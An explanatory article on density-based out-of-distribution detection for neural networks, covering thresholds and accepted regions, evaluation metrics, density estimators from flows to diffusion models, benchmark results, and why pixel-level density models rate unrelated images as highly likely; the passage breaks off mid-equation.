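# Density-based out-of-distribution detection and the set of inputs a network accepts as normal

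## What does it mean to define normal inputs by a density?

Density-based out-of-distribution detection is a way of deciding which inputs a trained neural network should act on. A developer fits a statistical model to the training data, and the system uses that model to estimate the probability density (probability per unit of volume) at each new input. If the density is above a cut-off, the network acts on the input. Otherwise, the system rejects the input, asks a person or falls back on a simpler method. The rule is meant to detect out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs, which come from a source other than the distribution behind the training data, such as a holiday photograph given to a network that classifies chest X-rays. The cut-off also divides all possible inputs into an accepted set and a rejected set, and any guarantee about the network's behaviour in use has to cover every accepted input.

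Networks need such a rule because they return an output for anything in the right format. A feedforward network passes its input through a series of layers. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a simple function to the result, and the numbers that come out are the layer's activations. In a ReLU network the function is the rectified linear unit, ReLU(u) = max(0, u), which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero. Huang, Kroening and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks*, work through a toy case with the input (0, 1) and three units in the first hidden layer. With their weights the sums come to 1, −2 and 1, so the activations are 1, 0 and 1. Later layers repeat the procedure, and a classifier finally reports the label whose output unit has the largest value.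 Some unit always has the largest value, so every input gets a label. (The part of a network that runs from the input to a chosen layer is a feature map, and many detectors measure density on its activations instead of on the raw input.)

Most possible inputs are meaningless. Images in CIFAR-10, a widely used collection of photographs, are 32 by 32 pixels in colour, so each image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each. About 10^7398 images are possible in this format, and nearly all of them look like television static. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images, and a good result on it is evidence only about photographs of that sort.

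### Score, threshold and accepted region

If p is the density of a distribution on a line, the probability that a random draw falls in a short interval of width w around x is roughly p(x) × w. In higher dimensions, volume replaces width. A density is therefore not a probability, and it can exceed 1 where the distribution is narrow. Nobody knows the true density behind a collection of photographs or sensor readings, so the developer uses one of several methods to compute an estimate, p̂.

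The score s(x) is the number that the detector assigns to an input x. In the simplest case it is p̂(x) itself, or more often the logarithm of p̂(x), which puts all inputs in the same order and avoids numbers too small for a computer to represent. The threshold t is the cut-off, and the accepted region is the set of all inputs whose score reaches it:

A = {x : s(x) ≥ t}.

Comparing a score with a threshold to decide whether an input is normal is still the standard set-up in current work such as *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026). In that paper, as in many others, a high score marks an input as abnormal rather than normal, but this choice of sign makes no difference to the method.

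If the estimate were perfect, A would be a density level set, the set of points whose true density exceeds a given value. (Some statisticians call this the upper level set and keep "level set" for its boundary.) *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) defines the level set for a level α as the smallest set, by volume, that holds at least a share 1 − α of the probability. For a standard Gaussian and α = 5%, this set is the interval from about −1.96 to 1.96, even though the density is positive on the entire real line. The approach rests on what Ruff and colleagues call the concentration assumption, that for some threshold, the region where the density exceeds it is non-empty and small. The assumption does not require abnormal inputs to be concentrated anywhere.

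Developers usually choose t using only normal data. They keep some normal inputs out of training, score them, and set t so that a chosen share of them pass. To accept 95% of 1,000 such inputs, they set t to the 51st-lowest score, so that 50 inputs fail and 950 pass. This t is approximately the 5% quantile of the scores. Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020) use this method in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, choosing how many validation examples to discard and reading off the corresponding threshold. Keeping these inputs out of training matters because a flexible model can overfit, giving its own training points a higher density than new points from the same source. A threshold taken from the training scores would then reject more than 5% of normal inputs in use.

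### An example with two bumps

Suppose that a sensor reports one number and that the machine it monitors has two normal modes of operation. In 70% of cases the reading follows a Gaussian centred on 0, and in 30% a Gaussian centred on 5, both with standard deviation 1. Writing φ for the standard Gaussian density, the density of normal readings is

p(x) = 0.7 φ(x) + 0.3 φ(x − 5).

The curve has a peak of height 0.279 at x = 0 and a lower one of height 0.120 at x = 5. Between them, it falls to a minimum of 0.016 near x = 2.7. If the score is the density itself, the accepted region changes with the threshold as follows.

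| Threshold t | Accepted region | Total length | Normal readings accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | −2.6 to 7.2 | 9.8 | 99.3% |
| 0.03 | −2.1 to 2.1 and 3.3 to 6.7 | 7.6 | 95% |
| 0.15 | −1.1 to 1.1 | 2.2 | 51% |

When t is below 0.016, the density at the bottom of the valley, A is a single interval that includes the valley, where readings are typical of neither mode. When t rises above 0.016, A splits into two intervals. When t rises above 0.120, the height of the lower peak, the detector rejects nearly every reading from a mode that makes up 30% of normal operation. Even the 95% setting rejects about 9% of readings from the mode at 5, compared with about 3% from the mode at 0, because a single density threshold rejects a larger share of readings from the rarer mode.

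Statisticians record such splits and disappearances in a level-set tree, whose branches are the separate pieces of the region as the threshold rises. Chen, Genovese and Wasserman (2016), in *Density Level Sets*, point out that the tree shows how the pieces connect but not their geometry, and that nobody can look at a level set directly in more than three dimensions. Images have more than three dimensions, so we can't plot the pieces of A directly, and there may be a great many of them.

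### Two kinds of error

A detector errs when it rejects a normal input (a false rejection) or accepts an OOD input (a false acceptance). A stricter threshold reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. Ruff and colleagues recommend a strict threshold where missing an anomaly has serious consequences, as in medical diagnosis or fraud detection, but warn that it can cause too many false alarms in a system that monitors a large stream of data.

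Choosing t as a quantile fixes the false-rejection rate at about 5%, provided that normal inputs in use resemble the held-out ones. It does not fix the false-acceptance rate, which depends on which OOD inputs turn up, and the normal data contain no information about that. Whether accepting or rejecting an input is an error also depends on which distribution the input came from, but the score depends only on the input itself. Ruff and colleagues use the distribution of cats as an example. A dog comes from a different distribution, while a LaPerm, a rare breed of cat, is an unusual draw from the cat distribution. Both may be rejected for having low density, but only the LaPerm would be a false rejection.

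Researchers measure false acceptance by picking a particular OOD collection, such as photographs of other objects, and running the detector on it and on normal inputs. A common measure is the false-acceptance rate at 95% acceptance, which is the share of OOD inputs that pass when t is set so that 95% of normal inputs pass. Papers usually call it FPR95, for "false positive rate", which can mislead because papers differ on which class is positive. In *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), normal inputs are the positive class, so a false positive is an OOD input that passes. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026) count OOD inputs as positive in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, so a false positive is a normal input that the detector flags.

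The other common metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), doesn't require a threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen normal input scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD input. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) describes 100% as perfect and 50% as uninformative. Swapping which class counts as positive and reversing the score to match does not change the AUROC.

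AUROC measures how well a detector ranks inputs, but a deployed detector accepts inputs that score above a single threshold. Suppose one detector scores 10% of OOD inputs above every normal input and the rest below every normal input. Its AUROC is 0.90, and at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal inputs, it also accepts 10% of OOD inputs. Suppose a second detector scores 10% of normal inputs below every OOD input and the rest above every OOD input. Its AUROC is also 0.90, but to accept 95% of normal inputs, its threshold must fall within that lowest 10%, so it accepts every OOD input. AUROC alone is therefore a poor guide to how much OOD material A contains.

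### Bishop's proposal

The idea of thresholding a density to protect a neural network goes back to Bishop's *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* (1994), a conference version of which he presented under the same title in 1993. Companies hesitated to use networks because nobody could demonstrate that a trained network would keep giving reliable outputs in routine use, and Bishop singled out novel input data as an important potential source of errors. He described a quantitative procedure for assessing novelty and tried it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines that carry several phases at once. Morningstar and colleagues credit him with first proposing a one-sided threshold on the log-likelihood (the logarithm of the density) for OOD detection. They report that a model trained on four classes of data detected data from a fifth, using feature vectors of 16 dimensions, but they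 suspect that the result owed something to luck or to the small number of dimensions.

Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods that ML researchers believe about OOD detection*, reconstruct Bishop's argument for rejecting low-density inputs as a choice between two hypotheses, that the input came from the normal distribution, with density p_in, or that it came from some other distribution, with density p_out. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the rule with the fewest false acceptances at a given false-rejection rate rejects an input when the ratio p_out(x) / p_in(x) is large. Because p_out is unknown, Bishop suggested treating it as a constant, on the idea that novel inputs may turn up anywhere in a large area. The ratio is then large exactly where p_in(x) is small, so the optimal rule is a threshold on the density of normal data. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent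 Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, add that under the same assumption the density also gives the best possible AUROC, because it ranks inputs just as the ratio does.

In the sensor example, suppose abnormal readings are spread evenly between −10 and 15, a range of length 25. The false-acceptance rate is then the length of A divided by 25, or about 30% at t = 0.03. A cruder rule that accepts one interval and cuts 2.5% of normal readings from each end would accept everything from −1.8 to 6.4. That interval is 8.2 units long, so the rate would be 33%. No rule that accepts 95% of normal readings has a lower rate than the level set A, because A is the smallest set that holds 95% of the probability.

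The optimality result depends on the assumption that abnormal inputs are uniformly distributed. If the abnormal readings came mostly from a fault that produces values near 0, the same threshold would accept nearly all of them and the result would not apply. Ruff and colleagues observe that well-known detectors make the uniform assumption implicitly, and that authors often leave such assumptions unstated even though they are critical to the method. Some assumption about abnormal inputs is unavoidable. Järve and colleagues cite a theorem by Fang and others that no method can learn to detect every kind of OOD input perfectly from normal data alone.

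### The form of a verification claim

There is another use for the accepted region, which does not depend on guessing where abnormal inputs will come from. Write f for the function that the network computes and P for a property that its output should have, for instance that a steering command stays within safe limits. Formal verification, which means mathematical proof about a network's behaviour on an entire set of inputs, aims at claims of the form

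for every x in A, property P holds of f(x).

Vorobyov and Ilyushin (2026), in *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism*, state the general problem this way for an arbitrary admissible set. A verification program searches for a counterexample, an input in the set for which P fails, and proves the claim if it shows that none can exist. Researchers most often study local robustness, where the set is a small ball around one example and P requires the network to give every input in the ball the same correct label. Replacing the ball with A is much more demanding.

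"P held on the test set" means that P holds for each of f(x₁), …, f(xₙ), where x₁, …, xₙ are the test inputs. If these inputs are a fair sample of normal data, the result also supports an estimate of how often P fails on normal data. But it doesn't support any conclusion about accepted inputs that the source of the test set would never produce.

A proof that P holds throughout A would cover such inputs, including every false acceptance. Given that proof, a system that acts only on inputs in A never acts on an output that violates P, wherever the input came from. But P has to make sense for every input that passes the threshold. "The label is correct" does not work, because an image of static has no correct label.

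A contains every such input, even if nothing in the world would ever produce it. Morningstar and colleagues illustrate this with a Gaussian in 100 dimensions. Its density is highest at the origin, so the origin passes any threshold that any other point passes. But the 100,000 samples they drew clustered at a distance of about 10 from the origin. In practice a sample never lands near the origin, so a test set drawn from this distribution won't show what a network does there. A verification program must still account for the origin, because if P fails there, the claim about A is false.

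Raising t removes points from A and never adds any, so a claim proved at one threshold holds at every higher one, and a claim that fails at one threshold may become true as t rises. But the origin of that Gaussian is the last point removed, and the detector would reject practically all the normal data long before t was high enough to remove it.

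## How is a density estimated and turned into a rule for accepting inputs?

Unlike a 100-dimensional Gaussian, photographs and sensor logs have no known formula for their density, so a developer has to fit an estimate p̂ to examples. The developer must first choose whether p̂ is a density over raw inputs, such as the pixel values of a CIFAR-10 image, or over the output of a feature map, which has 512 entries in a common image classifier. The feature map can come from any network with intermediate activations, including a language model. Raw inputs and features can lead to very different accepted regions.

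### Densities over raw inputs

An autoregressive model predicts an input one value at a time. It relies on the identity

p(x) = p(x₁) · p(x₂ | x₁) · … · p(x_d | x₁, …, x_{d−1}),

which holds for every distribution. A network reads the values so far and outputs a probability for each possible next value, which for a pixel means 256 numbers that sum to 1. To score an image, the program looks up the probability of the value that actually occurs at each position and adds the logarithms. A model that has learned nothing gives every value a probability of 1/256, so every CIFAR-10 image scores −8 × 3,072 = −24,576 bits, and training raises this total on the training images. The result is an exact probability under the model. (It is a probability rather than a density because pixel values are discrete, but this doesn't affect the order of the images.)

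A variational autoencoder (VAE) treats each input as the product of a shorter hidden vector z. The model draws z from a standard Gaussian p(z), and a decoder network turns z into a distribution p(x | z) over inputs. The density of x is then the integral of p(x | z) p(z) over all z, which nobody can compute exactly for a neural decoder. A second network, the encoder, therefore proposes a distribution q(z | x) over the hidden vectors that could have produced x, and Jensen's inequality gives

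log p(x) ≥ E_q[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z)).

The expectation measures how well the decoder reconstructs x from the proposed vectors. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. A VAE detector uses the right-hand side as its score, which is only a lower bound on the log-density. The gap equals the divergence between the encoder's proposal and the correct distribution p(z | x), and varies from input to input. Suppose one image has a log-density of −100 and a gap of 10, and another has a log-density of −105 and a gap of 2. Their bounds are −110 and −107, so the detector ranks them in the wrong order.

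Normalising flows have no such gap. A flow is an invertible network g that sends each input x to a point z = g(x) of the same dimension, and the developer assumes a simple density p_Z for z, usually a standard Gaussian. The density of x then follows from the fact that g moves probability around without creating or destroying any. In one dimension, with g increasing, inputs between x and x + w land in an interval of length about g′(x) · w that starts at g(x). Both intervals hold the same probability, so

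p_X(x) · w ≈ p_Z(g(x)) · g′(x) · w.

Dividing by w and letting w shrink to zero gives p_X(x) = p_Z(g(x)) · g′(x). If g may also decrease, the factor g′(x) becomes |g′(x)|. For example, if g(x) = x/2 and z is a standard Gaussian, then p_X(x) = φ(x/2)/2, which is twice as wide and half as high as the standard bell curve.

In d dimensions, g behaves near x like a linear map, whose matrix is the Jacobian J(x), the table of partial derivatives of each output with respect to each input. A linear map multiplies volumes by the absolute value of its determinant. A small cube of volume v around x therefore becomes a slanted box of volume |det J(x)| · v, and the same argument gives the change-of-variables formula

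log p_X(x) = log p_Z(g(x)) + log |det J(x)|.

When g is a chain of layers, the layers' Jacobian determinants multiply, so their logarithms add. A general determinant takes on the order of d³ operations, which is too slow for images, so designers choose layers whose determinants are fast to compute. A coupling layer splits its input into halves a and b, keeps a, and replaces b with b · exp(s(a)) + t(a), where s and t are ordinary networks. Inverting the layer means subtracting t(a) and then dividing by exp(s(a)). The Jacobian is triangular, so the log-determinant is the sum of the entries of s(a). Some researchers restrict the layers further so that a verification program can analyze the flow.

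Because of the determinant term, densities also depend on the coordinates. Järve and colleagues illustrate this by applying an increasing function to a set of samples. The point x = 0.5 has a higher density than x = 2 before the transformation and a lower one afterwards. A density fitted to features can therefore rank inputs differently from a density fitted to pixels. Pixel densities often rank OOD images above normal ones, which is a large part of why researchers turned to features.

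### Gaussian classes and the Mahalanobis distance

The best-known feature detector comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They take a trained classifier and model the features of each class as a Gaussian, with a separate mean for each class and one covariance matrix for all of them. Write h(x) for the feature vector of x, N for the number of training inputs and N_c for the number in class c. The estimates are

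μ_c = (1/N_c) Σ h(x_i), summed over the training inputs of class c,

Σ̂ = (1/N) Σ (h(x_i) − μ_{y_i})(h(x_i) − μ_{y_i})ᵀ, summed over all training inputs, where y_i is the class of x_i.

The squared Mahalanobis distance from x to class c is (h(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ̂⁻¹ (h(x) − μ_c), which measures each deviation relative to the spread of the data in that direction. The detector computes this distance for every class and uses the negative of the smallest value as its score. It accepts x if the smallest value is below a cut-off.

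Suppose there are two features and two equally common classes, with means (0, 0) and (4, 0) and shared covariance diag(1, 4). The squared Mahalanobis distance from a point (u, v) to the first mean is u² + v²/4. If the Gaussian assumption holds, 95% of each class lies within a squared distance of 5.99 of its own mean (the 95% quantile of the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom), so we use 5.99 as the cut-off. The point (2, 0) is midway between the means, at a squared distance of 4 from each, so the detector accepts it even though the fitted model gives each class a probability of one half there. The point (0, 3) is farther from its nearest mean in Euclidean distance (3 compared with 2), but its squared Mahalanobis distance is only 9/4 = 2.25 because the second feature varies more than the first. The detector therefore ranks (0, 3) as more normal than (2, 0).

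The accepted region in this example consists of two ellipses, each 4.9 wide and 9.8 tall. They overlap between u = 1.55 and u = 2.45, so the region is a single piece that connects the classes.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian assumption by its connection to the softmax layer, the last layer of a standard classifier, which turns linear functions of the features into class probabilities. If the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, the quadratic term in h is the same for every class and cancels in Bayes' rule, leaving a linear function of h, as in a softmax layer. The converse doesn't hold, because multiplying every class density by the same function of h leaves the class probabilities unchanged. A softmax classifier is therefore compatible with many non-Gaussian densities, and a detector of unfamiliar inputs depends on the common factor that the classifier leaves undetermined.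 Lee and colleagues also found that assigning each image to the class with the nearest mean was about as accurate as using the softmax layer. This is evidence that the model separates the classes well, but since the common factor doesn't affect classification, it isn't evidence that the density is right away from the classes.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors* (Sun, Ming and colleagues, 2022) tested the assumption that each class's features follow a multivariate normal distribution and rejected it for each class at the 5% level. With thousands of examples per class, such a test also rejects for slight deviations, so detection results are a better guide to how much the assumption harms detection.

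Lee and colleagues added two refinements. They shifted each input slightly in the direction that raises its score before scoring it, and they combined the scores of several layers in a weighted sum. They tested a ResNet (a widely used type of image classifier) trained on CIFAR-10, with house-number photographs from SVHN as OOD inputs. With the threshold set to accept 95% of normal images, the detector accepted 45% of the house numbers using the plain score and less than 4% using both refinements. However, they had tuned the refinements on 1,000 images from each collection, so the tuning used the same kind of OOD input as the test. When they tuned on adversarial images instead (normal images altered slightly to mislead the classifier), the detector accepted 24% of the house numbers. With CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, as the normal data, it accepted 58%, compared with 8%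 after tuning on house numbers.

One general reason to distrust such refinements is that a shift that raises scores can also raise those of OOD inputs. Wang and Xiao (2026), in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that a refinement improves AUROC only if it corrects the order of more pairs of normal and OOD inputs than it spoils. They also prove that if a refinement changes the order of even one pair that the original score separated, there are normal and OOD distributions for which it lowers AUROC. In their experiments, a rule for moving features towards the known classes raised AUROC on held-out data from the source benchmark but consistently lowered it on the target benchmarks.

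### Kernels and nearest neighbours

Kernel density estimation doesn't assume any particular shape. It places a bump on every training point and averages the bumps. Suppose that a single feature took the values 1, 2 and 6 in training and that the bump is exp(−u²/σ²), where u is the distance to the training point. With a bandwidth of σ = 1, the average is 0.52 at 1.5, between two neighbouring training points, and 0.01 at 4, in the gap. With σ = 3 it is 0.68 at 1.5 and 0.55 at 4. The bandwidth thus largely determines whether the accepted region includes the gap. (Dividing by σ√π makes the average a proper density.)

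Bishop used this method in 1994 on inputs with only 12 dimensions (Erdil, Chaitanya and colleagues, 2020, *Task-agnostic Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Kernel Density Estimation*). It works poorly in higher dimensions, where training points are far apart. When Järve and colleagues fitted a kernel estimate to all the features of a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC was about 0.60, not much better than chance.

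Erdil and colleagues get around this by estimating many densities in one dimension. A convolutional layer outputs a stack of filtered images, called channels, and they average each channel to a single number. For each channel c of each layer l they then compute a kernel estimate p̂_lc from 5,000 randomly chosen training images, with a bandwidth based on nearest-neighbour distances. The final score is a weighted sum,

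S(x) = Σ α_lc · p̂_lc(x), summed over all layers and channels.

They obtain the weights α_lc by logistic regression, with training images as normal examples and adversarially altered copies as OOD examples. Because the estimates don't use class labels, the method also works on networks that aren't classifiers. Among other uses, they apply it to a network that outlines brain structures in MRI scans and performs badly on a different type of scan of the same patient.

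They argue that the regression accounts for dependencies between channels, but a sum of one-channel functions can do this only partly. Suppose that in normal images, two channels are always either both high or both low, equally often. An input with one channel high and the other low has a typical value in each channel, so its score is halfway between the scores of the two normal patterns, and no choice of weights can make it lower than both.

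Sun and colleagues scale each feature vector to length 1 and compute the distance r_k from the new vector to its k-th nearest neighbour among the training vectors. They accept the input if r_k is at most a cut-off λ, which they choose so that about 95% of normal inputs pass. For CIFAR-10, they use k = 50.

To see why this amounts to thresholding a density, consider a ball of radius r_k around a point z in m dimensions. Its volume is V_m · r_k^m, where V_m is the volume of a ball of radius 1. The ball holds k of the n training points, so the probability per unit of volume is roughly

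p̂(z) = k / (n · V_m · r_k^m).

A large r_k means a low density, so a cut-off on r_k defines an estimated level set. With the training values 1, 2 and 6 and k = 2, the distance r_2 is 0.5 at the point 1.5 and 2 at the point 4, so the density estimates are 0.67 and 0.17. Sun and colleagues call the method non-parametric level-set estimation. Scaling the feature vectors to length 1 also discards their original length, so if the detector accepts one vector, it accepts every positive multiple of it.

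On an ordinary classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted an average of 31% of OOD images across five collections, and the Mahalanobis detector accepted 38%. The Mahalanobis detector still did better on three of the five collections, including house numbers (9% compared with 25%), but it accepted 84% of the scene photographs in Places365. Sun and colleagues then retrained the network with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls features of the same class together and pushes those of different classes apart. This lowered the nearest-neighbour average to 11%, a much larger improvement than dropping the Gaussian assumption had given.

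### Diffusion models on encoder features

Recent work fits much more flexible densities to features. Järve and colleagues take feature vectors from a fixed ResNet-18 and train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove noise. They mix each vector z with Gaussian noise ε,

z_t = α_t z + σ_t ε, with α_t² + σ_t² = 1,

where the share of noise grows with the time t. The network learns to predict ε from z_t. Its average squared error gives a lower bound on the log-density, much as in a VAE.

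To get the log-density itself, they use the fact that the predicted noise, divided by −σ_t, estimates the gradient of the log-density at that noise level. These gradients define a velocity v(z, t) that carries each feature vector along a smooth path to a point in a Gaussian. The model has become a normalising flow in continuous time, and the change-of-variables formula takes the form

log p₀(z(0)) = log p_T(z(T)) + ∫ ∇·v(z(t), t) dt, integrated from 0 to T.

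The divergence ∇·v is the rate at which the motion expands volume, so its integral replaces the log-determinant. A program follows the path in 50 steps and estimates the divergence with random probes. Järve and colleagues call the result the exact likelihood. It is exact for the fitted model, up to numerical error, but that model may be far from the true distribution of features.

Järve and colleagues also tried leaving out the integral and using only log p_T(z(T)), the log-density of the endpoint. In theory this discards part of the density, but it gave a higher AUROC in four of six comparisons. They note that the network learns the noisier levels first, so the endpoint separates OOD inputs earlier in training.

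In *Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models for Multi-Encoder Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Bhuyan (2026) fits diffusion models to the features of three pretrained networks, or encoders, and combines them into one detector. Log-densities over different features are not on a common scale, so Bhuyan replaces each one with the share of held-out normal images that score lower. An extra recalibration step is included because there are two models per encoder. The detector uses the smallest share, so a low score from any encoder is enough to reject the image.

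The accepted region is then the intersection of the encoders' accepted regions. If three independent encoders each rejected 5% of normal images, together they would reject 1 − 0.95³ = 14%. To keep the total at 5%, each may reject only about 1.7%, so each encoder's region must be larger than if it worked alone. Bhuyan proves that the combination catches at least as many OOD inputs as any single encoder at the same cut-off. This doesn't guarantee that it beats the best encoder at the same false-rejection rate, because the cut-offs then differ.

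### Which scores are densities?

| Score | What the number is |
|---|---|
| Autoregressive model | Exact probability of the raw input under the model |
| VAE | Lower bound on the log-density of the raw input |
| Normalising flow | Exact density of whatever it is fitted to, inputs or features |
| Mahalanobis distance | Ranking by the density of the nearest class |
| Weighted sum of channel densities | Ranking only |
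| k-th-neighbour distance | Ranking by a density estimate that need not integrate to 1 |
| Diffusion model, full formula | Density of the features, up to numerical error |
| Diffusion model, endpoint only | Ranking only |
| Smallest share across encoders | Ranking only |

A score that only ranks inputs is enough to define an accepted region, because applying the same increasing function to the score and the threshold doesn't change which inputs pass. A true density is needed only for calculations that use its value, such as the probability of a region or the ratio between two models' densities.

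But a score can rank inputs differently from the density it stands for. In the two-class example, the density of all normal features is half of one Gaussian plus half of the other. The point (0, 3.8) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of 3.61, so the detector ranks it as more normal than the midpoint (2, 0), whose squared distance is 4. The combined density is higher at the midpoint, 0.0108 compared with 0.0065 at (0, 3.8), because both classes contribute there and the detector uses only the distance to the nearest class.

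Even an exact density over features is not a density over inputs. The change-of-variables formula requires an invertible map, and a network that reduces 3,072 pixel values to 512 features is not invertible. Many images can have the same feature vector and therefore get the same score.

### Results on image benchmarks

OpenOOD, a widely used benchmark suite, divides OOD datasets into near ones, which resemble the normal data and are hard to detect, and far ones, which are easier. In 2025, Järve and colleagues used it to compare the methods below, with CIFAR-10 as the normal data and the same ResNet-18 features for every method. The relative Mahalanobis distance is the ordinary Mahalanobis distance minus the distance to a single Gaussian fitted to all classes together. All entries are AUROC values.

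| Score | CIFAR-100 (near) | Tiny ImageNet (near) | SVHN (far) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k-th-neighbour distance | 0.897 | 0.916 | 0.927 | 0.932 |
| Relative Mahalanobis | 0.888 | 0.908 | 0.918 | 0.922 |
| Diffusion density | 0.865 | 0.881 | 0.933 | 0.934 |
| Diffusion endpoint | 0.885 | 0.902 | 0.939 | 0.946 |

The diffusion scores are slightly better on the far pairs and worse on the near ones. Training the diffusion model took about 200 minutes on a graphics processor, whereas the simplest density models took less than a minute on a laptop processor. On ImageNet-200, the diffusion density averaged 0.52 on near pairs and 0.64 on far ones. A Gaussian that ignores correlations between features reached 0.71 and 0.77, and nearest neighbours reached 0.82 and 0.93. Järve and colleagues suspect that their diffusion model was too small for the dataset's 200 classes or needed longer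 training.

Differences in AUROC can be small compared with differences in the share of out-of-distribution inputs a detector accepts. With the contrastive features of Sun and colleagues, the nearest-neighbour detector accepted 2% of SVHN images but 39% of CIFAR-100 images when its threshold was set to accept 95% of CIFAR-10 images.

Bhuyan's 2026 results show how much detection depends on the encoder. CLIP learned to match images with captions, DINOv2 learned from images without labels, and ResNet-50 is a conventional classifier. The normal data are again CIFAR-10. CIFAR-10C adds blur, noise and other corruptions to CIFAR-10 images. Each cell gives the AUROC of a diffusion density, then that of nearest neighbours on the same encoder's features.

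| Encoder | SVHN | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10C |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 0.977 / 0.930 | 0.841 / 0.911 | 0.907 / 0.921 |
| DINOv2 | 0.868 / 0.978 | 0.964 / 0.976 | 0.569 / 0.867 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.762 / 0.970 | 0.770 / 0.775 | 0.981 / 0.936 |

Nearest neighbours perform better in seven of these nine comparisons, so the extra work of learning a density is seldom worthwhile here. Depending on the encoder, the diffusion result ranges from 0.77 to 0.96 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.57 to 0.98 on corrupted images, and a different encoder does better on each. DINOv2 separates similar kinds of object well, but its training made its features insensitive to blur and noise, so a density over them barely changes when an image is corrupted. Bhuyan could predict this weakness without any OOD collection by blurring normal images, adding noise to them and measuring how far the log-density fell. Across the six models,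 a larger fall always went with a higher AUROC on CIFAR-10C.

The combined detector reached 0.951, 0.942 and 0.963 on the three collections. At least one individual encoder did better on each collection, but none did well on all three. A developer who doesn't know what kind of OOD input to expect can't choose the right encoder in advance.

Swapping the two CIFAR collections makes the task harder. With CIFAR-100 as the normal data and CIFAR-10 as the OOD data, nearest neighbours on DINOv2 features scored 0.930, while the Mahalanobis detector on a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-100 scored 0.483, slightly worse than chance. The collections overlap (both contain trucks, for example), so some of the supposed errors are images a person would also call normal.

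Many image networks average each channel over the whole picture before the last layer, so their features lose information about how much the channel varied across the picture. *DAVIS* (Hassan, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) adds a multiple of each channel's standard deviation to its average and leaves everything else unchanged. The method was tested on Swin-B, an image network trained on the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, with five image collections far from the training data. The nearest-neighbour detector's average false-acceptance rate fell from 69% to 37%. On iNaturalist, a collection of plant and animal photographs, the rate fell from 68% to 16%, but the detector still accepted 66% of scene photographs from Places.

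## Why do density models accept inputs unlike anything they were trained on?

Densities over pixels lost favour after two groups reported the same failure in 2018. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained Glow, a normalising flow made of coupling layers, on CIFAR-10 photographs. The model gave SVHN house numbers a higher log-density than the photographs, where they had expected a lower one. The same thing happened when they trained on Fashion-MNIST (small greyscale pictures of clothing) and tested on MNIST (handwritten digits). The table gives their averages in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p̂(x) divided by the number of values in the image, so a lower figure means a higher density.

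| Training collection | Training images | New images from the same collection | Unrelated images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 3.386 | 3.464 | 2.389 (SVHN) |
| Fashion-MNIST | 2.902 | 2.958 | 1.833 (MNIST) |

New photographs and house numbers differ by 1.075 bits per dimension, or about 3,300 bits over an image's 3,072 values, so a typical image of a house number has a density about 2^3300 times that of a typical photograph. A threshold low enough to accept 95% of photographs accepts almost every house number. Images of a single colour had the highest density, at 0.589 bits per dimension.

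Choi, Jang and Alemi (2018), in *WAIC, but Why?*, independently found the same effect. Their Glow model had an AUROC of 0.075 on house numbers, meaning that a house number had a higher density than an in-distribution image in 92.5% of pairs. Its AUROC was much higher on shrunken ImageNet pictures (0.938) and random noise (1.000). Choi and colleagues also altered meaningless inputs to raise their density under a VAE trained on MNIST, and the AUROC on these inputs was 0.

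Nalisnick and colleagues ruled out several easy explanations. An autoregressive model and a VAE behaved like Glow. Averaging five separately trained Glow models made almost no difference. House numbers had the higher density throughout training, so stopping early would not have helped. A model trained on house numbers, however, does not give photographs a higher density.

Density models also accept unfamiliar inputs outside images. Laboratories can identify bacteria from short stretches of DNA, but many of the sequences they encounter come from uncatalogued bacteria. In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an autoregressive model on 250-letter sequences from 10 classes of bacteria discovered before 2011 and tested it on 60 classes discovered after 2016. The AUROC for separating the new classes from the old was 0.626. The log-density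 depended heavily on the share of letters that were G or C, so an unknown bacterium could score well just because its DNA was rich in those two letters.

### High density with little probability

Samples drawn from the CIFAR-10 model never look like house numbers, even though the model assigns house numbers a higher density than CIFAR-10 images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) builds on this observation. A region with high density but very little volume holds little probability, so the model almost never samples from it.

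A Gaussian shows how large the effect can be. Take a standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions, the size of a CIFAR-10 image, as the exact density of normal inputs. In nats (units of the natural logarithm) its log-density is

log p(x) = −1536 · log(2π) − ‖x‖²/2,

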